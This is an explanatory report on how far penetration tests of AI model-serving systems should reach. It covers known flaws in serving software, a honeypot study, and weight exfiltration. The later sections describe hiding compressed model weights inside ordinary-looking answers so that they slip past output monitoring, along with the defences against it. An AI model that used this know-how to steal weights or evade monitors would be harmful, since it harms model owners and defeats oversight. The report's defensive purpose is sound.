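# Penetration testing of AI model-serving infrastructure: how often and how broadly

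## Model-serving systems and the tests run on them

A penetration test is an authorised attempt, limited in time and scope, to break into a computer system and report how the testers got in. Many kinds of organisation buy such tests, and the practice long predates modern artificial intelligence (AI). Companies that serve AI models have a particular reason to care about testing because their systems hold model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its owner. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, puts the reported cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million and the cost of running a stolen copy of such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Besides the weights, a thief would need little more than the model's architecture, which is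 harder to keep secret.

How often a company should test, and how much of its system the tests should reach, depends first on what the system contains.

### The path of a query

A company that sells access to a model accepts customers' requests at a public API (application programming interface). The model stays on a server, and customers get only its answers, an arrangement that Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* describes as common for large models. Software at the API checks each customer's credentials (authentication) and enforces a rate limit on requests. The limit stops one customer from flooding the service. It also restricts how much anyone can learn about the model by collecting its answers, which is the basis of model extraction. Some services filter the incoming text here too.

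A router then passes the query to an inference server with spare capacity. The inference server is the software and machine that load the weights and compute the answer. Most of the computing happens on accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs), each with its own fast memory. The chips read the weights from that memory on every pass through the model. The work spreads over many chips, so data also crosses the links between chips, machines and racks. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes this machinery in some detail.

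The system returns the answer to the customer and writes logs. Google points out that an application may store prompts and responses, that prompts can contain emails or code, and that the API behind the application may keep separate logs. This makes the logs worth stealing, and defenders also use them to detect theft.

A company that sells a model's answers cannot easily keep the weights on a machine with no route to the internet, as many companies can with their most valuable file, because the machine that holds the weights has to respond to outside users at all hours. RAND identifies this need for constant availability as a constraint on how far a company can isolate its models.

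### The path of the weights

During training, the software periodically saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, from which a failed run can resume. According to Google's primer, the developers usually pick one checkpoint when training ends and move it to a model hub (many companies call it a model registry), often in a new file format that bundles the weights with the architecture. Inference servers download the model from the hub. When the service starts, each server copies the weights from its main memory into accelerator memory, where they stay for as long as the service runs.

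One model exists in many copies: old checkpoints, the registry's version, and another set for each group of machines that serves it. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" as a separate attack route and notes that one forgotten copy can undo otherwise comprehensive security.

A company can encrypt the weights on disk and on the network, but an accelerator needs them unencrypted in memory to calculate with them. Confidential computing, a hardware feature that isolates a running program from the machine's operator, helps only partly. According to Jain and colleagues, it encrypts traffic between the host and the accelerator and controls which code may read accelerator memory, but the weights in that memory remain unencrypted. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for the most demanding level of protection, likewise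 treat data in accelerator memory as unencrypted during computation, and they ask for tamper protection around that memory. They add that the threat models of commercial accelerators exclude physical attack. Jain and colleagues also say that most inference runs without confidential computing because it slows responses by roughly 10 to 20 per cent. They give no measurement to support "most", and they are proposing a defence of their own, but the slowdown gives companies an obvious reason to leave the feature off.

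Some of the company's own staff and software must have access to the model weights. Thiergart and colleagues list training, inference, fine-tuning and research into the model's internal workings as activities that need direct access. RAND's experts disagreed sharply over how many people should be authorised. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

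When the company rents its hardware, it controls the software, but a cloud provider owns the servers and the links between them. Jain and colleagues describe three positions from which an outsider might read the weights without touching the serving software: another customer's machine on the same network, another customer's accelerator on the same high-speed links, and physical access to the server. A company with its own data centres may not share them with other customers, but it still has technicians and suppliers. A test limited to the public API covers none of these positions.

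### The kinds of test

A hypothetical example helps distinguish the tests. An inference server runs an outdated library with a known flaw, and a file on that server contains a password that also opens the model registry.

A vulnerability scan would report the library but would not connect it to the password. CIS Control 18, from a security checklist by the Center for Internet Security, describes vulnerability scanning as an automated check for known weaknesses that "stops there", sometimes with a person weeding out false alarms. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly defines it as identifying machines, their attributes and the associated vulnerabilities.

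Penetration testers could get into an inference server through a vulnerable library, find a password there and try it on the registry. NIST's *penetration testing* entry notes that most penetration tests look for combinations of vulnerabilities that give more access than a single one would. It also notes that testers typically work under specific constraints. Those constraints affect the result as much as the testers' skill does. If the scope (the systems, methods and hours open to the testers) ends at the inference server, the testers can report the password but can't show what it opens.

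A red-team exercise starts from a goal, such as reaching the weights. It lasts longer than a penetration test, and the defenders usually get no warning. The team might phone an engineer instead of attacking the library. Canadian government guidance, in myctrl.tools' *CA-8(2) Penetration Testing*, says these exercises extend penetration testing to the organisation's ability to defend itself, so the findings include whether the defenders noticed and how soon.

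In attacker emulation, testers use only the known methods of a chosen kind of attacker, even if an easier way in exists. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) applies this idea to financial firms as threat-led penetration testing. Its definitions, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 1 Definitions*, call for a test on live production systems that mimics the "tactics, techniques and procedures" of real attackers. A red-team exercise may limit the team to a chosen attacker's known methods or let it improvise.

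The same regulation defines purple teaming as joint work by the testers and the defending staff, or blue team. In the invented case, the testers would tell the defenders that they were about to use the password, use it, and then look for the alarm with them. This removes surprise but produces a list of missing alarms much faster.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of flaws. Participants choose what to test and mostly see the public side of a service, so the model registry may go unexamined for years.

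In continuous monitoring, software collects and analyses system activity around the clock and raises an alert when, for example, an inference server logs in to the registry at an odd hour. It involves no attacks, but is easy to confuse with continuous testing, in which software launches or simulates attacks all year.

| Activity | What goes in | What comes out | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
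| Vulnerability scan | A list of machines and a database of known flaws | A list of matches, some of them false | Which known flaws do we have? |
| Penetration test | Skilled testers, a scope, a few days or weeks | Working routes into the system, with evidence | How far could someone get through these systems? |
| Red-team exercise | A goal, wide permissions, uninformed defenders | An account of the attack and of the response | Would we stop someone who wanted this asset? |
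| Attacker emulation | Intelligence on one kind of attacker | A record of which of its methods worked | Would this attacker's usual methods succeed here? |
| Purple-team exercise | Testers and defenders together, a list of attack steps | A list of steps that raised no alarm | Which attacks can we see? |
| Bug bounty | Public rules and prize money | Irregular reports from outsiders | What have we and our testers missed? |
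| Continuous monitoring | Logs and other records of activity | Alerts, and evidence for later investigation | Is something wrong now? |

"Red-teaming" has a second meaning in AI, which causes much confusion. AI developers use the word for attempts to get harmful answers from a model, for instance with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to disregard its safety training. Someone who extracts instructions for a weapon this way has found a fault in the model, though the servers may have worked perfectly. So when a company says it "red-teamed" a new model, readers can't tell from this whether an intruder could copy the weights. The two activities overlap when a prompt causes the serving machine to run an attacker's code. RAND counts such prompts among the routes to weight theft but excludes prompt injection (hostile instructions inside a model's input) that doesn't have this effect. The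 same distinction applies to penetration tests of a serving system.

### RAND's scales of attackers and defences

A system that could stop an amateur might not slow an intelligence agency, so a test result means little without a stated attacker. RAND's 2024 report defines five operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5, which describe a single operation by its people, time, money and existing access. Each class includes the abilities of the classes below it. The report also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and a system at each level can withstand the class of the same number. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the attacker definitions in full.

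| Class | Resources of one operation | Example | Matching level, with one of its measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker | SL1: multifactor authentication |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A professional hacker working alone | SL2: weights only on servers, never on local devices |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources and more access | A disgruntled employee | SL3: staff work with the weights only through software that hinders copying |
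| OC4 | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | A foreign intelligence agency on a standard operation | SL4: hardware limits on how fast data can leave the weight store |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | SL5: weight storage on a completely isolated network |

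RAND also gives each level a benchmark, a list of measures, including testing duties, that it estimates are the minimum needed. These benchmarks are informed guesses, drawn from interviews with about thirty experts, about what would produce the outcome each level claims. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed completely about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND's wording is also more cautious at higher levels. It says an SL1 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them.

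SL5 is not yet achievable for public model-serving. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it, and called for more research into running production models at that level. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Its protected network supports development, training and internal use but has no external connections, so a model that serves the public would have to run outside it.

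The scales are two years old, but people in the field still use them as a shared vocabulary. In 2026 RAND kept the attacker classes unchanged and renamed the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5, to distinguish them from new levels for research secrets. The acknowledgements of the SL5 draft list the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic, though the draft cautions that a listing does not imply endorsement. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) presents its defence as a way to move from SL3 to SL4. A commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, gives the opinion, not based on an audit, that the leading AI companies are at roughly SL3. Google DeepMind's safety framework describes its security levels as "generally aligned with RAND SL N", and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls that qualifier vague. The framework's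 footnote explains that the alignment covers RAND's goals and principles but not the concrete measures. Two companies can therefore both claim SL3 when one means that it has achieved a security outcome and the other means that it has completed a checklist.

### Three separate choices

Whoever plans a penetration test has to decide how often to run it, how much of the system to include and which attacker to imitate. NIST's penetration testing control, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *CA-08 Penetration Testing*, leaves blanks for each organisation to fill in with the frequency and the systems. An optional addition to the control, reproduced on the same site, covers red-team exercises that simulate adversaries, and the organisation chooses those exercises too.

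The frequency of testing, its breadth, and the capability of the attacker it simulates can vary independently. A weekly scan of every machine is frequent and broad, but it looks for little beyond the known flaws that an OC1 amateur could exploit. A yearly attack on the weight store by a team working like an intelligence agency is rare and narrow, but it simulates an attacker at roughly OC4. A company that says it "tests annually" has disclosed the frequency of its tests, but not their breadth or the kind of attacker they simulate.

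## Which systems a test has to include

A penetration test should generally include every system from which an attacker could reach the model weights or the inference servers. Many of these are machines that customers never see, so a test limited to the public API could miss ways to steal the weights.

### Working backwards from the weights

To apply the rule, a company starts with the places that hold the weights: the inference servers, the model registry, and wherever old checkpoints are stored. It lists every system that can read from those places or send them commands, then repeats this for each newly listed system until it finds no more. The test has to include the starting places and every system on the list, because an attacker who controlled any of them could get to the weights, either directly or through other systems.

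A network diagram shows only some of the routes an attacker could take from one system to another. A build server may have no network connection to the inference servers and still supply all the code that runs on them. An engineer's laptop in another country provides a route to the registry if the registry password is saved on it.

Applied strictly, the rule can bring most of a company into scope, because nearly every laptop can reach something that can reach something else. But systems in scope don't all need the same attention. It makes sense for testers to spend most of their days on the short paths and the rest checking that the barriers on the long ones hold. The payroll system can stay out of scope if nobody can get from it to anything on the list, but a tester should take an hour to check this, since the company may be wrong about it.

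### The gateway and the serving software

The API gateway receives customers' requests and holds keys to the services behind it, though it stores no weights. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, has a feature for checking the connection to an outside tool, and anyone who can call that feature can make the gateway run a program of their choice. Hammouchi and Lenzini built a decoy and recorded 601 attempts to abuse this feature (*InferD*, 2026). A test that sends only ordinary customer queries would miss management features like this one.

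The serving software sits behind the gateway, and researchers have found serious flaws in all the widely used packages. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes three flaws in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server that together could give an outsider with no password full control of the server. Wiz lists model theft first among the consequences. The Hacker News (2025) gives two of the three flaws scores of 8.1 and 7.5 on CVSS, the standard severity scale from 0 to 10, where 9 and above is critical. A company that fixes the highest-scoring flaws in a scan report first might leave both for later, even though an attacker could combine them with the third to take over the server.

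The crossing is more direct in vLLM, another popular package. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) describes how an attacker can run commands on a server that hosts a video model by sending a link to a malicious video in a normal API request. A default installation requires no credentials, and according to the advisory, setting an API key does not remove the danger. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, gives the same flaw a severity score of 9.8.

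SGLang, a third package, has had the flaw most relevant to this report. It lets a remote attacker copy all the model's weights if the operator has set no API key. The attacker uses the server's own functions for sending weights to other machines and doesn't need to run code on it. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published this and five other SGLang vulnerabilities on 30 July 2026, when no patch was available for any of them. Another of the six gives out API keys when the operator has set only the administrator's key. Action1's *CVE-2026-15969* scores two of the remaining four at 9.8. CERT/CC's main advice was to keep untrusted networks away from these interfaces. Testers can check whether a company has done so only if they may connect from several places inside its network.

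Some of these flaws spread when developers adapted files from one another's projects. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traces one such mistake through several projects, whose internal messaging channels accepted data from anyone and unpacked it with pickle, a Python format that can run code when opened. Oligo, which sells software for detecting such attacks, first found the mistake in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024. It then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM (severity 9.3) and Modular's Max Server. The vulnerable SGLang file begins with a comment attributing it to vLLM. Oligo also counted thousands of such channels open to the internet, some clearly belonging to working inference servers.

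Most of the projects fixed their copies. Oligo calls SGLang's fixes incomplete, and reports from the following year support that judgement. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) reported the same kind of open channel in another part of the program on 16 July. An earlier CERT/CC notice describes a flaw in SGLang's scheduler, which it says accepts connections on every network interface by default. *Three RCEs in SGLang*, by Antiproof, which found that flaw, scores it at 9.8 but lists a reachable scheduler as a condition of the attack. (RCE stands for remote code execution, running one's own commands on someone else's machine.) The two accounts leave some doubt about what a given installation exposes, so testers should try connecting to the scheduler's port themselves. When one package turns out to have a flaw,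 they should look for it in every other package the company runs.

The largest counts of exposed servers are for Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) describes a flaw, with a severity score of 9.1, that lets a stranger read parts of an Ollama server's memory, and puts the number of servers facing the internet at about 300,000. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* found 175,000 hosts in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning, with a core of 23,000 producing most of the activity. The totals probably differ because the servers were counted on different dates and in different ways. Both counts are weak evidence about large AI companies, which have little reason to serve customers through Ollama, but they show that people often put model servers online without meaning to offer them to everyone.

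### Containers, scheduler and accelerators

Serving software usually runs in a container, a package that separates a program from the rest of its machine, so an intruder who takes over Triton may still be confined to one container. But Wiz's earlier NVIDIA findings include two ways to escape a container, one of them from 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server* notes that the Triton news came two weeks after a vulnerability in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to accelerators. An attacker with both could have gone from an outside request to the host machine and everything else on it. A test that covers the serving software but stops at the container would report only the first half of that route.

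A scheduler decides which machine runs which job, so control of it can mean control of the whole cluster. Ray, a common open-source scheduler, accepts jobs without authentication by design. Its maintainers say that operators are responsible for isolating it in a strictly controlled network. Many operators have not done so. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) report in *ShadowRay 2.0* that more than 230,000 Ray servers are exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of their earlier research, though some are honeypots. They watched attackers submit a job to one machine and then use Ray's ordinary scheduling functions to run malicious code on every other machine in the cluster. These attackers mostly mined cryptocurrency, but someone could have used the same access to steal model weights. The maintainers regard the lack of authentication as a feature, so there is no fixed version to install,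 and a tester has to check how the network around Ray is configured.

The lowest layer is the accelerators and their drivers, the programs the rest of the machine uses to control them. The evidence for attacks at this layer comes from demonstrations. Jain and colleagues cite TunnelS, an attack in which a host with modified drivers copied accelerator memory at high speed while the connecting link was idle, without interrupting the victim's work. Such a raw copy would be useful to a thief, who could work out the layers and their sizes from the bytes alone because serving software stores weights in large, continuous blocks and reads them in a predictable order. Testers should at least find out who can change a driver on each machine, and what that person could then read.

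### Registry, build pipeline and staff accounts

Attackers can add malicious models to a registry as well as steal from it, so a test should cover both who can write to it and who can read from it. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026), an entry in the US government's catalogue of flaws, describes how an attacker could run code on vLLM servers older than version 0.22.0 by publishing a malicious model on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The entry also lists Red Hat's commercial AI products as affected. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* describes a similar flaw in SGLang, scored at 9.8, in which the hostile code is in a text template stored with the model. If a company's researchers can copy public models into the registry that supplies its production servers, a single download may give a stranger's code access to the weights.

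The build pipeline turns source code into the software that production servers run. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2015* (2026) warns that a model-loading flaw in vLLM affects automated build jobs and developers' machines as well as live services. A build machine typically holds credentials for publishing new software, which makes it a more valuable target than its role suggests.

Untargeted attacks often compromise staff accounts. Check Point Research (2025) analysed Shai-Hulud 2.0, a campaign that compromised more than 600 packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, and 25,000 repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub. The malicious packages stole developers' passwords and cloud credentials during installation. They also registered infected computers as build machines under the attackers' control. A web developer with no connection to the AI work could have installed one of these packages.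 If that developer's account can start a build of the serving software, the account is in scope under the rule.

### Partners and the building

A cloud provider, a contractor who maintains the cluster, and an outside group that evaluates a model before release may each have access that leads to the weights. How much of their systems the test should include depends on what access they have. An evaluator who works through the public API has a key, possibly with some filters switched off, and the company can test what that key gives access to without touching the evaluator's computers. If the evaluator receives a copy of the weights, the rule covers the site where that copy is stored as much as the company's own registry, though the company will need the evaluator's consent to test that site.

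The last layer to test is the building's physical security. Jain and colleagues cite Hermes, a demonstration in which researchers used a device on the link between processor and accelerator to record the traffic, then reconstructed a neural network from it without loss. The device didn't alter the traffic, so nothing on the server would have looked wrong. For a company with its own data centre, a test under the rule includes trying to get someone to the racks and checking whether anyone would notice added hardware.

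### Who probes exposed AI servers

Counting exposed servers doesn't show who looks for them, so Hammouchi and Lenzini, at the University of Luxembourg, built InferD to find out. It is a honeypot, a decoy with no real use, so every visit to it is suspicious. A single server imitated 14 services, including Ollama, vLLM, LiteLLM and the APIs of commercial AI companies. No model ran behind them. The program chose each reply from a set written in advance, with small variations, and recorded what the visitor tried to do. A rule in the operating system blocked outgoing connections so that attackers could not use the decoy against anyone else.

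Over eight weeks from May to July 2026, the decoy received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses in 61 countries. The first arrived within hours, though nobody had advertised the server. Of the addresses, 71 per cent sent a single request, and 64 per cent of all requests were only for the front page or the list of available models. A substantial share of the addresses belonged to well-known scanning services that map the internet. Visitors who named a model mostly asked for ones small enough for a consumer graphics card. Hammouchi and Lenzini suggest that these visitors were looking for free computing capacity, but add that a decoy that imitates Ollama naturally attracts tools designed for small models.

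The 601 attempts on the LiteLLM decoy were more serious. They came from three addresses and carried a program for collecting credentials. It was written to search the machine for about 80 named settings that commonly hold keys, including those for OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud, and then use the server's own cloud identity to open password stores. A second version appeared three days after the first and could also collect Azure identities and list the contents of a cluster run by Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers. The program returned what it found inside a normal-looking reply, so a defender who watched only for unusual outgoing connections would have missed it.

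This program is the study's most useful result for deciding the scope of a test. The people who wrote it wanted whatever the gateway could give them access to, not the gateway itself. On a real system, that might include the storage that holds the model weights.

The study can't show how a capable state or a determined competitor would behave. It used one server in one place, and the researchers call the deployment a check that the instrument works. The decoy also answered in milliseconds, where a real model takes seconds, and a careful attacker would have noticed. Nobody used the decoy's false keys, but the researchers had not planted any where thieves look for them, so that result means little. In RAND's terms, most of the recorded traffic looks like the work of OC1 or OC2 attackers. Even these attackers find an open service within hours, which is a good reason to have testers search for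 servers missing from the company's list.

Model services are left exposed partly because of how the software is designed. Hammouchi and Lenzini point out that AI serving software is commonly built to run on a trusted network, which the operator has to provide. They cite a survey by Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) of 320,102 publicly reachable model services, many of which lacked both authentication and encryption.

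### What operators leave out, and why

Few companies give testers everything the rule would include. The usual exclusions have decent reasons behind them, and each one hides something.

Many tests use a staging copy, a smaller duplicate for trying out changes, instead of production. A failed attack on the live service could cut off paying customers, and testers on live machines may see customers' prompts. With accelerators, the copy can differ greatly from production, because few companies will keep a second full cluster idle. The SGLang flaw that CERT/CC published on 16 July exists only while a subsystem meant for models with heavy computing and memory demands is running. A staging copy with a small model on one machine might never switch it on. Staging also tends to have its own passwords and network rules, so a test there is unlikely to reveal a forgotten key in production. One compromise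 is to let testers look for attack routes in production and try anything risky on the copy.

A company cannot legally authorise an attack on someone else's computers, so the test excludes systems belonging to the code host, the cloud provider and any contractor. The company can still test its own side of each connection. For example, it might give the testers one developer's GitHub token and ask how far they can get with it.

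Banning social engineering, such as deceptive emails and phone calls to staff, avoids humiliating employees and creating conflict for managers, but it also excludes one of the most obvious ways to get a privileged account. A good substitute is to assume that the deception has worked and give the testers an ordinary employee's account on the first day. This doesn't show how many employees would have been deceived, but in any sizeable company at least one probably would be, and what an attacker could do next matters more.

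Testing at fixed hours lets the company keep engineers ready in case something breaks, but it also guarantees that the people who would notice an attack are awake. The Ray attackers described by Lumelsky and Elbaz kept a remote connection open for 22 hours and held their processor use to about 60 per cent to avoid attention. A test confined to weekday afternoons can't show whether anybody would notice such an attack overnight.

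Exclusions also add up. A test that excludes production systems, third parties, staff and testing at night may cover little more than a web address. Its report can be accurate and still give a board of directors almost no information about how well the model weights are protected.

### Testing on rented hardware

Renting accelerators strictly limits what a company can test. The large cloud providers' published rules broadly allow customers to attack the virtual machines, applications and accounts they run themselves, but forbid attacks on other customers and on the providers' own systems. The rules are reasonable, since a test of shared equipment could expose another customer's data or stop its work. But they also exclude many of the places from which, according to Jain and colleagues, an outsider might read the model's weights. Jain and colleagues add that the company serving the model can't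 audit who shares its equipment or what those other customers can do.

A company can narrow the gap by opening a second account with the same provider and checking, within the provider's rules, whether a neighbouring customer could connect to its servers. This would catch a badly separated network, one of the openings that Jain and colleagues describe, but not an attack through the accelerator links. To test those links, the company could buy one server of the same type and let testers attack it in a laboratory, since they may not do so in the data centre. It would learn about the hardware, but not about how the provider has configured it.

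The remaining questions are for the provider. A large customer may be able to negotiate a joint test or the right to read the provider's own test reports. If it gets to read the reports, it should ask what those tests left out. A customer that rents whole racks doesn't share them with other customers, but the provider's technicians still have access to them. The customer's report should list whatever nobody has tested as untested. Otherwise readers may assume the accelerator links are secure because the report doesn't mention them.

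### An example: one model on a rented cluster

Suppose a company has trained a model and serves it from eight rented machines with 64 accelerators in total. LiteLLM receives customers' requests, Ray distributes the work and SGLang runs the model. The machines download the weights from cloud storage at start-up. A build system on the same private network packages new versions of the software and restarts the servers. The company hires two testers to work office hours for two weeks.

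| System | Typical narrow test | Test under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Public API and gateway | Customer functions, on a staging copy | Management functions too, in production |
| SGLang servers | Only through the gateway | Also directly, from inside the private network |
| Containers and Ray | Left out | Attempts to get from one container to the host and to other machines |
| Weight storage and old checkpoints | Left out | Every account that can read or replace them |
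| Build system | Left out | Attack starting from one developer's token |
| Staff accounts | Left out | Accounts that the company hands to the testers |
| Cloud provider's equipment and site | Left out | No direct attack; a check from a second account, and the provider's reports |

In the narrow test, the testers find that the gateway requires a key for every request and rejects malformed input. They report only two minor faults, both on the customer website.

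The engineers, however, have set no key on the SGLang servers, because only machines on the private network, including the build system, can connect to them. A developer who works on the website installs a compromised package of the Shai-Hulud kind, and the attackers get a token that can start build jobs. From the build system they connect to an SGLang server and use the flaw that CERT/CC published on 30 July to get the complete weights. This route does not pass through the gateway, so the narrow test could not have found it.

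In the wider test, the company gives the testers the website developer's token on the first morning. They start a build job, search the private network from there and find inference servers that accept management commands without a key. Before 30 July, the testers might not have known about the flaw that lets an attacker take the weights, but they would still have reported the missing key. Setting a key and limiting which machines may connect takes little effort. The engineers would need to set both the ordinary key and the administrator's key, because if only the administrator's key is set, an attacker can use another of the six flaws to get the server's keys. A short retest would show whether they had set both.

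## Weight theft and model extraction

In the example above, the attackers broke into a private network and copied the weights from an inference server, which is called weight exfiltration. A competitor can also get much of a model's value without a break-in through model extraction, in which it opens accounts, asks a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers.

Exfiltration gives the thief the complete model, but the thief has to break in and then move a very large file before anyone stops the transfer. Extraction produces only an imitation, but each query looks like normal use of the service, which the attacker may be paying for. A company that is well protected against one could still be vulnerable to the other, so it has to test for them separately.

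### How long it takes to move the weights

A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 1 terabyte. The time a thief needs to copy it out is

time = size of the weights / permitted outbound rate

At 1 gigabit per second, copying out a terabyte of model weights takes about 2.2 hours, so a thief could finish overnight. If the company limits outgoing traffic to 1 megabyte per second, the same theft takes about 11.6 days, which gives defenders a reasonable chance of noticing it. This is why RAND's SL4 limits how fast data can leave the weight store.

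The formula uses the size of what the thief sends, which can be much smaller than the file on the server. Compressing the terabyte 16-fold shrinks it to 62.5 gigabytes. Sending that at the slower rate takes about 17 hours, so the limit gives the defenders less than a day instead of more than a week.

The rate has to be the total across all machines that hold the weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* gives the example of an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For a terabyte model, each server would send 100 megabytes, which takes 100 seconds at 1 megabyte per second. A limit on each server would do almost nothing against this attack. The formula also covers only theft over the network. An outbound limit doesn't affect someone who carries a drive out of the building or uses one of the hardware routes that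 Jain and colleagues describe.

A company can limit how much data leaves its inference servers, but the limit must leave room for customers' answers. An attacker who controls a server can hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers to accounts the attacker also controls. How much a company could lose this way depends on how much the attacker can compress the weights and how much hidden data the answers can carry.

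### How far the weights can shrink

Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, commonly to a half or a quarter of their original size. They can't go much further, because the compressed model has to answer queries quickly. A thief can compress the model more because the copy doesn't have to be usable while it is being sent. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that the thief can send a copy badly damaged by compression and repair it afterwards with some extra training, which costs far less than training a model from scratch.

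To test how well this works, they divided each layer's weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest match from a short list of typical patterns, so they only had to store the list and each match's position in it. They repeated the process on the remaining errors, then decompressed the model and trained it further on public text.

The main experiment used Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 per cent. The original model, at 16 bits per parameter, scored 56.5 per cent. A copy compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter scored 54.9 per cent after repair training on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01 per cent of the number used to train the original. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is nearer 14. At 0.58 bits per parameter, the score fell to 48.4 per cent.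 A model with random weights did no better than guessing after the same repair training, so the repaired copies must have got their knowledge from the compressed weights.

The results for a larger model are worse for the thief. Qwen2-7B's score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 at about 1.5 bits per parameter, and to 61.2 at 2.26 bits. But it had only a twentieth as much repair training as the smaller model, so this doesn't show that larger models compress badly. Brown and colleagues suspect the opposite, and suggest that 160-fold compression might work for Llama-3-70B. For that model, however, they measured only how far the compressed weights differed from the originals, and didn't test the performance of a repaired copy. A company planning a test can treat 14-fold compression as demonstrated on one small model, and anything near 100-fold as speculation.

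Brown and colleagues also estimated how long a theft would take. In their threat model, the attacker already controls an inference server and can read the unencrypted weights, but has no physical access. The defenders inspect all outgoing traffic, so the weights have to leave inside normal-looking answers. The time in days is

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model in bits, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the data that each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. This is the earlier formula with the permitted rate broken into its parts. They assume a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, or 3.6 terabytes, which is their guess at something like GPT-4. They let the attacker control up to 200,000 of 100 million daily accounts and hide data in up to a tenth of each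 answer. Putting their figures into the formula gives these times:

| What each account receives in a day | Full-size weights | Weights compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same, plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The type of output a service sends its customers matters even more than compression. Adding video to a text service enormously raises the permitted outbound rate, so a company that does this should then repeat its exfiltration tests. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the machines that produce images and speech separate from those that hold the language model, so that the language model's own outbound rate stays low.

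The paper then assumes that the defenders have a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing the theft on any given day, so a theft lasting T days succeeds with probability (1 − 0.001)^T. For the text service, compression raises the chance of success from about a quarter of 1 per cent to 83 per cent. This result is very sensitive to the assumed detection rate. With a 1 per cent daily chance of detection, the compressed theft would succeed only about 15 per cent of the time. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore two things that would help the defenders: a busier thief is easier to notice, and compressing the weights on the victim's servers takes computing work that could show up in monitoring.

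Researchers tried three defences against weight theft. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress. The second defence was to rearrange the weights regularly so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together. An attacker can get around this with a known method, converting the pieces back to a standard arrangement. That method worked for a single layer, but rebuilding a whole model looked much harder. A watermark hidden in the weights did best. It records when and where a particular copy was in use, takes about a tenth of a second to compute, and survived further training of the model, but the researchers didn't test it against deliberate attempts to remove it. The watermark can't prevent theft, but if a stolen copy turns up, the company would know which server to investigate.

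### Checking answers for hidden data

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (November 2025) proposes a way to reduce s, the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. One of its authors works at Anthropic.

A language model picks each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same model, settings and seed can rerun a query and get almost the same answer. In the proposed system, the company logs every query, answer and seed, and a separate verification server reruns a random sample of the queries. The server flags an answer if it contains tokens that the model would hardly ever produce from that query and seed.

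The rerun is only almost the same because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. In the experiments, an honest run could have produced more than one option for about 2 per cent of tokens, and an attacker avoiding detection can hide data only in those. If each offers two options, it carries one bit, for an average of 0.02 bits per token. Without the check, an attacker could choose any token from a vocabulary of about 130,000 and send 17 bits per token, so the check would leave roughly 0.1 per cent of the original capacity.

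That is a simplified estimate, and the limit found in the experiments is looser. The researchers took 500 prompts from a public collection of chats and generated answers of up to 500 tokens with four open models of 3 to 30 billion parameters. They assumed that an attacker could use every token the check would have accepted. On the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, less than 0.5 per cent of the information in the answers could carry hidden data, which slows a theft at least 200-fold. Stealing a 1-terabyte model through 1,000 gigabytes of outgoing traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

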